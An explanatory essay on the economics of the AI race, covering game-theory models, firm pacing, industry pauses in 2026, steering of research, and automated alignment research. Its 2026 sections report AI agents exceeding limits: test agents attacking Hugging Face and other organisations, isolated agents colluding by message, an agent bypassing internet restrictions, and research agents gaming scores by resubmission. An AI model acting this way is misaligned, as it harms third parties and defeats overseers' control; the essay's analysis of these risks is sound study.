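People often describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma. In that game, each side does better by building AI whatever the other side does, but both would be better off if neither built it than if both did. An agreement to pause would then need enforcement, because each side would want to break it even if it were sure the other would comply.

The essay *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* argues that this description is wrong if the risk of catastrophe is high enough. Suppose that two sides can each build superintelligence or pause. Winning is worth W, losing costs W, and a catastrophe costs each side D. The winner's AI causes a catastrophe with probability q. If both sides build, each is equally likely to win. One side's expected payoffs are:

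| | Rival pauses | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 0 | −(1 − q)W − qD |
| Build | (1 − q)W − qD | −qD |

If the rival builds, building is always the better reply, because the expected loss qD is the same either way. This is Tan's cancellation again. If the rival pauses, building is better only when (1 − q)W is greater than qD, which means

q < W / (W + D)

If a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, this threshold is 10 percent. With W = 10 and D = 90, the payoffs on either side of it are:

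| | q = 5% | q = 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0 | 0 |
| Build while the rival pauses | 5 | −10 |
| Pause while the rival builds | −14 | −26 |
| Both build | −4.5 | −18 |

The race is a prisoner's dilemma at 5 percent, but at 20 percent each side would rather pause if the other pauses and build if the other builds. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all help, and each will settle for a rabbit if the others might not help.

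According to the essay, a catastrophe is plausibly at least 99 times as bad as winning is good, which would lower the threshold to 1 percent. The essay cites Dario Amodei and Elon Musk, who have both put the risk at 10 percent or more. But the threshold depends on what winning is worth to the people who decide. One reader of the essay commented that superintelligence might save a leader from ageing and death. If the risk were below 50 percent, someone who valued winning as much as they feared catastrophe would keep building while their rival paused.

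Racing may also make catastrophe more likely, an effect the payoffs above leave out. According to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), much safety research aims to find out when a system has become too dangerous, which is useful mainly to developers willing to hold back at that point. A racing developer therefore gets less safety from its research at every level of capability.

If racing raises the risk enough, pausing can be the better reply even to a rival that builds. Suppose the risk is 5 percent when one side builds alone but higher when both race. Pausing while the rival builds is still worth −14, while racing is worth −90 times the risk. Once racing raises the risk above 15.6 percent, each side would rather pause if its rival builds, although it would still build if its rival paused. This is the game of chicken, in which two drivers head toward each other and each hopes the other will swerve.

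If the risk from a single builder is 20 percent and racing raises it above 29 percent, each side does best to pause whatever its rival does, so neither would need an agreement. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, likewise argue that self-interest could drive countries towards a moratorium on superintelligence.

It is hard to tell which of these games the companies are playing. Fudenberg and Koh report that at the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. He replied, "I think so." Amodei said he would prefer that as well. Hassabis's answer fits a stag hunt, since in a prisoner's dilemma he would do better to continue while the others paused. Amodei's preference fits either game, because in both everyone prefers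 a joint pause to a race. Neither man had to give anything up by saying so, which makes their answers weak evidence of which game they are in.

Even in a stag hunt, each side needs to be fairly sure that the other will pause before it pauses itself. With the payoffs above and a risk of 20 percent, pausing is the better choice if the rival is more than 44 percent likely to pause too. At a risk of 11 percent, just past the threshold, the rival has to be about 90 percent likely to pause. A side willing to keep an agreement might therefore still race because it could not tell whether its rival was doing the same.

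## When competitors slow down without being forced

A company might slow down without an agreement if it expects its rivals to slow down too. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, work out when two firms can sustain that expectation. Each firm can choose any speed from a complete pause to full speed and change it at any time, whereas in their earlier model a firm that stopped could never start again.

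### A safety threshold that moves

The new model has a safety threshold, which stands for the level of capability that safety research and public institutions can cope with. It rises at a fixed speed g, measured as a fraction of the firms' full speed. There is no danger while the more advanced firm stays at or below the threshold. Once that firm goes above it, both firms face a hazard, and a disaster would end the profits of both. Until then, each firm's profit is

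e^(α × own capability − β × rival's capability)

so a firm gains from its own progress and loses, though less, from its rival's (α is larger than β).

Two firms that are level at the threshold can race at full speed forever, or they can avoid all danger by pacing, which means advancing exactly as fast as the threshold rises. Pacing gives up a fraction 1 − g of the progress each firm would make by racing. Each firm's profit growth falls by α per unit of its own lost progress and rises by β per unit of its rival's. Pacing together therefore lowers each firm's profit growth by (1 − g)(α − β) in exchange for avoiding the hazard.

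The hazard may grow as the firms get further above the threshold, so Fudenberg and Koh convert it into an effective hazard. This is the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold worth exactly as much to a firm as the actual, changing one does. They then ask which kinds of behaviour are stable, in the sense that neither firm would gain by departing from them alone:

- If the effective hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is stable and permanent pacing is not.
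- If it is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, both are stable.
- If it is above (1 − g)α, pacing is stable and racing is not.

The upper limit contains α instead of α − β because it applies to a firm that slows down alone. Its rival keeps advancing, so nothing offsets the firm's loss.

Suppose developing at full speed raises a firm's profit at a rate of 20 percent a year and lowers its rival's at a rate of 10 percent a year, and the threshold rises at half of full speed. The firms discount future profits at 30 percent a year. These numbers come from an example by Fudenberg and Koh, divided by ten to make them plausible as yearly rates. The limits are then 5 and 10 percent. The table gives the value of each course of action as a multiple of the firm's current yearly profit, assuming the hazard is the same at any distance above the threshold. In the last column, the firm starts at the threshold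 with a lead of one year's full-speed development, which its rival takes two years to close.

| Hazard per year | Both pace | Both race | Leader slows until its rival catches up, then both race |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 4.00 | 4.17 | 3.79 |
| 9% | 4.00 | 3.45 | 3.40 |
| 12% | 4.00 | 3.13 | 3.22 |

At 4 percent, racing is worth more than pacing even if both firms pace, so neither would keep to the safe speed. At 9 percent, both would prefer to pace. But a leader that expects its rival to race regardless will also race, because racing is worth 3.45 and slowing down is worth 3.40. If the leader instead expected its rival to start pacing after catching up, slowing down would be worth 3.70. The same two firms could therefore race or pace at the same level of danger, depending on what they expected of each other. At 12 percent, the leader gains by slowing down for two years even if its rival never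 does.

More danger therefore makes restraint easier, as in Fudenberg and Koh's earlier model but not in Tan's. The danger depends on the more advanced firm, so only that firm can remove it, and only until the other firm catches up.

Pacing also becomes easier to sustain when firms care more about the distant future, since the hazard may be worst late in a race, and when safety research advances faster. But if the hazard starts at zero and rises in proportion to the distance above the threshold, racing can remain stable even when safety research advances almost as fast as the firms can.

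Pacing may also be unworkable for firms already far above the threshold. The danger continues during a pause, and a pause long enough for safety to catch up would mean giving up a lot of growth, so a leader in that position never stops racing.

The firms in the model always know where the threshold is, but real companies do not. One company might think its safety methods can easily handle current AI systems, while its rival thinks those systems are far beyond them. The first would believe it was pacing, but the second would think it was racing and race in response. The model also assumes that the threshold rises at the same speed whatever the firms do. If safety research needs access to the most advanced AI systems, as Bostrom expects, slower development would also slow the threshold's rise. On the other hand, Fudenberg and Koh count only the firms' lost profits as the cost of a disaster,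 and firms that cared about other people's losses would find it easier to hold back.

### Progress that rivals cannot see

In the middle region, firms can sustain pacing with a simple threat. Each firm paces as long as the other has always paced, and races forever after any breach. The threat is believable because racing is the best response to a rival that races. But it works only if the firms notice a breach in time.

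Fudenberg and Koh therefore consider what happens if each firm sees only the models its rival has deployed, and each model stays hidden for a fixed time before deployment. A firm can then race in secret for that long. When its rival finds out and starts racing too, the cheating firm has a lead the rival can never close.

The greater the hazard, the longer firms can keep models hidden before pacing becomes unstable. With the numbers above, the limit is about ten and a half months at a hazard of 6 percent and about six years at 9 percent. Pacing is unstable at hazards below 5 percent and stable at hazards above 10 percent, regardless of how long models stay hidden.

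A firm could therefore benefit from letting others see its unreleased work, for instance through an embedded evaluator, because its rivals would have less reason to suspect it of racing. Fudenberg and Koh assume that hidden models are harmless until deployment. If these models can cause a disaster before then, as the July 2026 attack by unreleased OpenAI models suggests, secrecy would also hide that danger.

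### When one company goes first

A single company could also try to start a slowdown by committing itself to one. According to UChicago Harris, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that if one firm can convincingly commit to moving more cautiously and investing more in safety, its competitors should slow down too, which can leave every firm better off. The paper's abstract is more guarded and says that commitment devices can improve welfare in some environments.

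Gan finds that such a commitment achieves much less than a common rule. If one of the three companies in the main case cuts the share of its computing power that goes to capability research from 50 percent to 0.06 percent, as the common rule would require, the other two cut theirs only to 35 percent. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 percent to 57 percent, only 27 percent of the reduction under the common rule. Most of this fall comes from the one company's own restraint, since the chance would have fallen to about 61 percent even if the other two had stayed at 50 percent.

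A milder commitment has even less effect on the other companies. If one company cuts its share to 10 percent, its rivals lower theirs from 50 to 46 percent, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 68 percent. A rule that held all three companies to 10 percent would lower that chance to 52 percent.

Rivals might even speed up. In Gan's model, they respond to a small cut by slowing down only if

value of the prize ÷ value of one company's business > N(N − 2)

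where N is the number of companies. Two effects pull in opposite directions here. When one company slows down, each of the others becomes more likely to win the prize, so it has more to lose in a catastrophe. But with three or more companies, a head start now also improves its chance of winning by more than before. The first effect is stronger when the prize is large.

With two companies, the right-hand side is zero, so the rival always slows down. With three, the rivals slow down only if the prize is worth more than three businesses. Gan's main case sets the prize at exactly three, so the rivals don't respond to a very small cut. With four companies, the prize would have to be worth more than eight businesses.

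The two findings are compatible because one concerns the direction of the rivals' response and the other its size. The models also differ in how a company uses the resources it saves. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, it puts them into safety, so a slower company is also a safer one, while in Gan's it uses them to serve customers.

The source of the danger also differs. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues focus on how safe AGI is when a firm reaches it, so a cautious firm protects everybody if it gets there first. In Gan's model, each company adds to the danger throughout the period, and two companies that keep racing are dangerous however careful the third is.

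In both models, firms choose how to behave once and then stick to it, so no firm can promise to slow down as soon as its rival does or threaten to speed up if its rival cheats. Such responses make pacing possible in Fudenberg and Koh's work, so Gan's 27 percent may be too low for an industry in which companies watch and respond to one another. It may also be too high, because Gan assumes that the company keeps its promise even though, at such a low research share, it would gain by speeding up again.

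A leader could also offer something in exchange for restraint. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) studies a pact in which a laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries with it. Such a pact can sometimes enforce itself, because a side that broke it would lose what it gets from the other. But when the rewards for being ahead are high, the pact can prevent a race only if the gap between the two falls within a certain range.

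Companies sometimes hold back for less cooperative reasons. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, point out that a firm may delay entering a market so that its rivals discover the problems at their own expense. If enough firms do this, too few enter. A delay alone therefore doesn't show that a company is trying to make the industry safer.

### Races between volunteers

Researchers can't experiment on the real AI industry, but they can observe how people behave in a small artificial race. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) analyses the choices of 338 people recruited online. Each played a company racing against one rival and chose Safe or Unsafe development in every round. Safe moved the company forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. Unsafe also earned more points immediately. Against a rival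 that chose Safe, Unsafe earned 2.4 points and Safe earned 1. Against a rival that chose Unsafe, they earned 2 and 0.6.

A race lasted at least five rounds, and from then on had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round. The company in front won 100 points, or 50 if the two had tied. But a company that won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything it had earned. Its chance of a setback was

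maximum risk × share of rounds in which it chose Unsafe

with a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. A company that lost the race kept its earnings from the rounds and faced no risk.

Before collecting the data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered a prediction that people would choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent. They found no difference. They had also predicted that people who were more willing to gamble in a separate test would choose Unsafe more often, but that prediction also failed. They added the 10 percent group later. People chose Unsafe frequently at every level of risk.

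The rules may explain why the maximum risk made so little difference. Suppose a race lasts nine rounds, the average, and one company always chooses Safe. If the other does the same, they tie and each earns 59 points. If the other chooses Unsafe just once, it wins the whole prize. Even with a maximum risk of 90 percent, its chance of a setback is only 10 percent, so it can expect about 99 points, compared with about 103 when the maximum is 60 percent. A single Unsafe choice is therefore very tempting in both groups. The maximum matters much more to two companies that always choose Unsafe, since each can expect 27 points at 60 percent and only 7 at 90.

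After the registered predictions failed, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns. The clearest was that participants responded to their rivals. When a participant was level with their rival and had chosen Safe in the previous round, the odds of switching to Unsafe were almost twice as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. This result held in every version of the analysis that included this comparison.

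The effect of falling behind, which gave the paper its title, is less certain. After a round in which both sides had chosen Safe, each step that a participant was behind raised their odds of choosing Unsafe by about 34 percent in one version of the analysis, a result that was barely statistically significant. In another version, which left out the participant's first-round choice, the increase was 27 percent and was not significant. The pattern also did not hold for participants who had just chosen Unsafe. If anything, they were more likely to choose it again when they were ahead.

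Every participant had a rival, so the experiment cannot show how much less risk people would take without one. It also could not test the shared danger in the models above, because a setback hurt only the company that suffered it. It does suggest that people match a rival's risky behaviour, even when they alone would bear the harm. This is a reason to take seriously the threat that sustains pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model, and to worry that a single breach, or a mistaken belief in one, could start a race.

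Companies may behave differently from volunteers playing for points. A company's board has lawyers, investors and months to think, and it may face the same rivals for years. A game with a known prize and risk also leaves out the disagreement about how dangerous AI is. Experiments like this can show that a mechanism affects people's choices under simple conditions, but not how strong it is in the industry.

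In August 2026, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had AI models play the same game, along with versions for three to five companies. They first checked whether the models understood the game. Models that recalled the rules well were sometimes poor at tracking the race or calculating expected payoffs. Some choices also changed when the researchers supplied correct arithmetic or relabeled the answers, although the rules stayed the same.

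The seven AI systems tested did not share a strategy. Two could choose Unsafe about equally often but respond quite differently to risk, to their rivals and to being behind. Adding more companies had no consistent effect. These results give no support to using AI models as cheap substitutes for people in experiments on races. They also show that we cannot use how often an AI system picks the safe option in a game to predict how it would advise a company in a race.

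### What companies did in 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic weakened its commitment to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The commitment was part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the precautions it will take as its models become more capable. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the new version dropped this pledge, and that Anthropic would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over its competitors. The change made a future pause depend on what rivals were doing, though it did not itself stop or restart any work.

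Fudenberg and Koh's model implies almost the opposite advice about leads. In the example above, with a hazard of 9 percent, a leader should slow down only if it is less than about three years ahead, because a rival further behind would take too long to catch up and start pacing. But the model assumes that the two firms are equally dangerous. A company that worries, as Anthropic does, about less cautious developers catching up would want a large lead before it paused.

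The pauses that occurred followed accidents. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that had been taking a test of hacking ability attacked Hugging Face. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, published in August, found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had been exchanging messages, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

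For two weeks, OpenAI paused part of the training that prepares its latest models for release, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it also delayed its largest planned training run of this kind until 28 August. It began releasing its new model, GPT-6 Astra, six days later. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had stopped outside tests of its models' hacking ability and paused the riskier parts of its training for several weeks.

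Other developers kept releasing models. Meta released one on 10 August (Hindustan Times, *Meta's newest open-weight AI model 'Muse Glimmer' launched*, 2026), and the Chinese company DeepSeek released an experimental one on 21 August (Bloomberg, *DeepSeek Unveils Test Model to Rival Anthropic's Opus 4.8*, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic did pause at around the same time, but each had just had an accident, so neither was necessarily responding to the other.

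In September, Amodei called for the industry to pace its development. Fudenberg and Koh note that Altman, Hassabis and Musk soon supported him. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and said Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety concerns (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, 2026).

OpenAI's next pause was broader. On 20 September, an agent in training got around a restriction on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run, then said it would pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models in which the models could operate software tools. The Press Trust of India reported this in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), while the Associated Press linked the pause to earlier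 incidents in which agents had probed American government websites. OpenAI set no end date and said it would resume when it was confident in its additional safeguards.

A few days later, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. The model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. OpenAI's rivals went ahead with their own models. Anthropic had launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and 9to5Google reported in *Google announces Gemini 4 Argon as its new frontier model* (2026) that Google had announced its most advanced model on 30 September. Google restricted access to the model at first.

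These episodes show that a leading company will sometimes give up time, and even a product, while its rivals continue. But they are weak evidence that companies will slow down to reduce a danger they share. A company whose agents attack other businesses may face lawsuits and lose customers, and it has little to gain from selling a model that exceeds its instructions. Like a volunteer in the experiment who chose Safe, it may be avoiding a setback of its own. A company would not have these reasons to slow down if its models behaved well in every test but were advancing faster than society could adapt. Outsiders also know about most of these pauses only from the companies themselves.

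On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It commits them to safety controls and outside audits, but Gan points out that it is voluntary, sets no penalties and does not limit how fast they develop AI. In Gan's model, each company would gain as much from speeding up as it did before signing.

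## Steering what automated research works on

Even if AI companies moved at the speed they would collectively choose, they could still research the wrong things. In Hopenhayn and Squintani's model, too many researchers work on the most valuable problems even when profit and social value rank every problem in the same order. The misallocation can be larger when the rankings differ.

### Why research goes where it does

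The theory of directed technical change explains what researchers work on by what they expect to earn from it. In simplified form, a company compares projects by

expected profit = profit per sale × number of sales × chance of success

Suppose a drug company can work on either a mild skin condition or a parasitic disease. The skin treatment would earn $200 from each of 1 million customers and has a 20 percent chance of success, so it is worth $40 million before research costs. The cure for the parasitic disease would earn $5 from each of 20 million patients and has a 30 percent chance of success, so it is worth $30 million. The company chooses the skin condition, although the parasitic disease does far more harm and is easier to cure.

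In *Distorted Innovation*, Acemoglu (2023) reviews evidence that research follows such incentives. One study found that a 1 percent larger market for a type of drug led to 4 percent more new non-generic drugs of that type. When the American Civil War cut off Britain's supply of American cotton, British inventors patented many new machines for spinning other kinds of cotton, but weaving patents did not jump. Past discoveries also make later ones in the same field easier, so a field that gets ahead tends to attract more research.

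AI most improves the chance of success on research problems where a computer can quickly check the answer, so companies will tend to shift research toward those problems even if solving them is worth no more to anyone than before.

Acemoglu estimates how far the market's choice is from the best one. Suppose that one of two competing technologies harms outsiders, and that sellers of both charge the same markup over cost. In the model,

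best ratio ÷ market ratio = (1 − τ)^(σ / (1 − δσ))

Each ratio compares how far the harmful technology has advanced with how far the alternative has. Here τ is the harm from the harmful technology as a share of the value it adds, σ is how easily one technology can replace the other, and δ is how much past progress in a field helps later research there.

For industrial automation, Acemoglu puts τ at 0.07, σ at 1.69 and δ at 0.23, which makes the exponent about 2.8 and the best ratio 18 percent below the market's. A harm of only 7 percent lowers the best ratio this much because a small difference in rewards moves many researchers, whose discoveries then attract others. For energy, the best ratio of fossil-fuel to clean technology is 56 percent below the market's, even when the estimate counts only climate damage to the United States. In medicine, the market favours treatment over prevention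 by a similar margin because treatments have higher markups.

The resulting losses are smaller than these gaps suggest, at about 1 percent of consumption for automation and 2 to 3 percent for energy. Acemoglu calls the estimates suggestive, and halving the assumed harm to workers reduces the loss from automation to 0.2 percent. Applying the formula to advanced AI would require a value for τ, and the chance of a catastrophe is much harder to price than a tonne of carbon dioxide.

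### When replacing workers pays better than assisting them

*Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* (Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson, 2026) describes different hypothetical AI tools for aircraft maintenance. One guides an untrained person through every step, so the airline no longer needs skilled mechanics. Another suggests tests to a trained mechanic, handles the paperwork and generates practice cases.

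Suppose an airline pays 100 mechanics $80,000 each, and they could earn $60,000 elsewhere. A tool that replaced them all would cost $7 million a year and save $8 million in wages. A tool that assisted them would cost $800,000 and produce extra work worth $1.5 million. The yearly gains and losses are:

| | Airline | Mechanics | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the mechanics | +$1 million | −$2 million | −$1 million |
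| Assist the mechanics | +$0.7 million | 0 | +$0.7 million |

The airline replaces the mechanics, although assisting them would create more value. It gains mainly by no longer paying them $20,000 more than they could earn elsewhere, which transfers money to the airline without producing anything. Acemoglu and colleagues cite evidence that firms target automation at jobs that pay such a premium.

They argue that developers then build what these customers want. Leading AI companies already know how to sell automation, and many researchers see a machine that can do everything people do as the field's highest goal. Acemoglu and colleagues want policy to favour tools that make human skill more valuable, especially by creating new kinds of work. In one example, a Chinese delivery platform added software that converted between text and speech. Couriers with impaired hearing could then speak to customers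 by phone, and their ratings caught up with those of other couriers.

Acemoglu and colleagues admit that their evidence of neglect is anecdotal. They also expect AI to work better as a collaborator than as a replacement because it is unreliable on its own, but this argument weakens as AI becomes more reliable. Gans, in *wtf is pro worker ai*, objects that their paper never makes clear what pro-worker AI is. Two of the paper's examples show the difficulty: an assistant that advises cleaners and checks their work, and an app that Amazon uses to direct and dismiss delivery drivers. Acemoglu and colleagues guess that the technology is much the same and that only the employer's purpose differs. If they are right, an official could not tell from the software which one to subsidise.

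### Steering when nobody compensates the losers

If a government could redistribute money at no cost, it could let companies choose the most productive technology, and it could then use the gains to compensate those who lost out. In *Steering Technological Progress*, Korinek and Stiglitz (2021) ask what a planner should do when such redistribution is impossible.

In one of their models, workers' share of income equals the share of tasks they do. Suppose output is highest, at 100, when machines do 40 percent of the tasks. The table shows what happens if the planner limits automation to 30 percent, or allows 40 percent and taxes the machines' owners.

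| | Output | Workers' income | Owners' income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% of tasks automated | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| 30% of tasks automated | 97.9 | 68.5 | 29.4 |
| 40% automated, with a transfer to workers | 100 | 68.5 | 31.5 |

Less automation raises workers' income by 8.5 but costs the owners 10.6. A tax could raise workers' income by the same amount at less cost to the owners, unless administration and tax avoidance used up more than a fifth of the revenue. The case for steering technology therefore depends on how badly the tax and welfare systems work.

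In Korinek and Stiglitz's framework, an innovation is more desirable if it raises demand for labour, if the workers it helps are poor, and if the goods it improves take a lot of labour to make. It also helps to make the goods that poor people buy cheaper. The planner would tax or subsidise each innovation according to who gains. In slightly simplified form,

tax = sum over all people of (change in income) × (1 − g)

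where g is how much society values an extra dollar for that person, compared with the average. Suppose an innovation brings owners $12 million and costs workers $5 million, and society counts a worker's dollar at 1.5 and an owner's at 0.5. The tax is $6 million for the owners' gain plus $2.5 million for the workers' loss. That exceeds the $7 million rise in total income, so nobody would pursue the innovation.

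Tools that assist workers can fail these criteria. If new software lets each driver deliver twice as many parcels, but lower prices raise demand by only 20 percent, the company needs 40 percent fewer drivers. Korinek and Stiglitz think something like this happened to drivers for ride-hailing companies. If each machine still needs people to work alongside it, better machines can raise wages more than better tools for workers do.

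In a revised version of the paper, Korinek and Stiglitz (2026) find that steering becomes more valuable as technology begins to reduce the value of labour, but only up to a point. Beyond that point, governments should rely more on redistribution, and steering should aim more at people's well-being than at their productivity.

### Developing protection before danger

In 2002, Bostrom proposed differential technological development, which means delaying dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangers. For example, suppose software for designing viruses will arrive in five years, and factories that can quickly make vaccines against them will arrive in ten. If each year in between carries a 2 percent risk of catastrophe, the total risk is nearly 10 percent. Delaying the software by three years and bringing the factories forward by two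 would remove the gap without giving up either technology.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano makes the related argument that faster growth now will make little difference in the very long run, because physical limits mean growth must eventually level off. But the order in which technologies arrive could make a lasting difference if it determined whether humanity survived.

In his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed d/acc, short for defensive acceleration. It emphasises speeding up work on protections such as vaccines, cleaner indoor air and secure software. Buterin prefers defences that people can use without a central authority deciding whom to trust. This approach avoids giving one government control over dangerous technology, but it may not be enough where attack is much easier than defence.

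### Who chooses the aim

Governments can use taxes to influence research without choosing projects. Korinek and Stiglitz point out that labour is the most heavily taxed input to production, which encourages companies to replace it. Suppose a worker earns $90,000 and taxes bring the employer's cost to $105,000. The employer will buy an untaxed machine for $100,000, even though the machine uses up more resources than the worker's labour is worth. Taxing labour and capital equally would remove this bias and leave companies to decide what to automate. But it would not stop an airline from automating to avoid paying a wage premium, or prevent dangerous research. Higher taxes on all capital could also discourage investment in machines that raise wages.

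A tax on a particular harm is better targeted, because the government chooses what to discourage and inventors choose the alternatives. Acemoglu discusses a study of car patents in 80 countries, which found that companies patented more clean technology and less dirty technology when carbon taxes raised fuel prices. This is good evidence that steering can work, but the effect may last only as long as prices stay high. Green patents surged when natural gas was expensive and declined once the American shale boom made it cheap.

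A public agency usually chooses the topics for subsidised research. It may follow scientific fashion, or applicants may use the agency's preferred terms to describe work they already wanted to do. Acemoglu cites a study of American defence research in which traditional contracts became less effective over time, while more open-ended support for new areas produced more successful innovations.

Prizes and purchase commitments let a sponsor choose the result and leave the method to researchers. A government might promise to buy 100 million doses of a vaccine at $10 each, creating a billion-dollar market for a vaccine whose recipients cannot pay. It would owe nothing if nobody succeeded. But the sponsor has to describe the result correctly, or it may have to buy a vaccine that needs colder storage than local clinics have. Companies must also trust the government to pay after they have spent their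 own money. A prize that goes only to the first to finish can cause a wasteful race.

The evidence on vaccines comes from policies that raised expected profits in other ways. American authorities recommended hepatitis B vaccination for all infants in 1991, and Medicare, a public insurance programme, began covering the full cost of flu vaccination in 1993. An earlier reform had protected makers of childhood vaccines from lawsuits. The economist Finkelstein found that clinical trials of the affected vaccines became 2.5 times as likely. Patents did not increase, perhaps because the necessary science already existed. The finding is therefore stronger evidence that demand speeds up development than that demand produces new discoveries. Acemoglu notes that the huge demand during the Covid-19 pandemic led to entirely new vaccines.

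Public computing power could matter more as AI takes over research tasks. A public body would buy or rent chips and give time on them to projects without paying customers, such as research on neglected diseases. The reviewers who choose the projects might favour well-known institutions or fund work that mainly makes AI more capable.

Governments could also require AI companies to reserve some computing power for safety research, or companies could promise to do so. The companies would probably decide what counted as safety, and they could choose work that also made their products easier to sell. They might also respond to the extra safety work by developing AI faster, as they do in Gan's model.

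### AI agents as safety researchers

Reserved computing power would be more useful if AI systems could do the safety research themselves. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), an August study from Anthropic and its collaborators, tested this on ten known faults in AI models. The faults included deception, agreeing with a user's false beliefs and obeying disguised harmful requests.

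For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read about earlier methods, wrote a training program and used it to train a small model for about 30 minutes on one chip. It then received a score, shared the result with the other agents and tried again. On each of three to five tests, the score was

(new result − original result) ÷ (perfect result − original result)

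so an improvement from 60 to 70 out of 100 closed a quarter of the gap. The agents had to maximise the geometric mean of these fractions, which is zero if any test shows no improvement. They could not see the test questions or copy answers from a stronger model. Chen and colleagues also rejected methods that clearly reduced the model's general ability.

For all ten faults, the top-scoring method also improved the model's result on an extra test that the agents did not know about. The methods that Chen and colleagues selected for further study also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. This is reassuring because a method that only exploited the original tests would probably have failed on new ones.

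Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas, giving each up to eight hours. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven faults that the researchers addressed, after an average of 6.4 hours. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. A more informative finding is that agents told to start from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction.

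In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 chose training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65 percent on an automated audit of the ten faults, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released after full alignment training. But Sonnet had been working to raise the score on that same audit, so the result does not show that the early version was nearly as safe in general.

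Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by agents that resubmitted the same model in the hope of a luckier score. None of these attempts became a reported method, but the agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

The study's main limitation is that people had already identified the faults and built tests for them. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that much alignment research consists of vague tasks that are hard to supervise. Agents could produce convincing work with errors that neither they nor people notice, and a company could then deploy a dangerous model it believed was safe. Chen and colleagues also warn that dangerous behaviour may appear only during tasks that last for days, which would make experiments on it much slower. Safety research could then fall behind capabilities research, where feedback comes more easily. Reserving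 more chips would not solve either problem if people did not know what to test for.

### What officials can know

Critics of steering often object that officials cannot tell which technologies will succeed. Acemoglu agrees that governments have often failed at "picking winners", and proposes that they correct measurable harms and leave companies to find the solutions. Officials can set a carbon tax by estimating the damage from carbon emissions, without knowing whether batteries will beat hydrogen. More ambitious policies have had mixed results. Support for heavy and chemical industries raised productivity in South Korea and Finland, but recent Chinese industrial policy has not raised productivity at the firms it supported.

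The harm can be hard to measure. When Acemoglu counts climate damage to the whole world instead of only the United States, the best policy changes from reducing fossil-fuel research to almost ending it. Estimates of the danger from AI vary even more, so a tax based on them could be much too high or too low. Officials are more likely to steer research well where they can check the result, as with a vaccine or a program that repairs security flaws.

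Another objection is that many technologies have both good and bad uses. Fritz Haber and Carl Bosch's early twentieth-century chemistry produced fertiliser that greatly increased harvests, and also explosives that killed millions of people. Subsidising or banning the research would have affected both. Governments can sometimes steer a later stage instead, for example by paying for vaccine factories rather than for all of virology. They can also influence who gets a technology first. A model that finds security flaws helps both attackers and defenders, but the people who maintain important software could get it a few weeks before anyone else.

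This works less well for research that makes AI models follow instructions more reliably. The same method that prevents accidents also makes a model more useful to an owner with bad intentions, and giving defenders a head start would not change that.

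## Changing the rewards for speed and sharing the gains

Steering research toward particular technologies leaves the reward for finishing first in place, and a company can rush a vaccine as easily as a chatbot. Governments could let companies choose their own speed but change the rewards for it, by charging companies for the danger they create or reducing the prize for being first.

### Races that last millionths of a second

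Researchers have measured a race of this kind in the stock market, where high-frequency traders use computers to buy and sell within fractions of a second. Suppose a share trades on two exchanges, and its price jumps from £10.00 to £10.02 on one of them. For a moment, an old offer to sell at £10.00 remains on the other. The seller rushes to cancel it, while other traders rush to accept it and gain 2 pence a share. They all see the same jump, so the profit goes to whoever reacts fastest.

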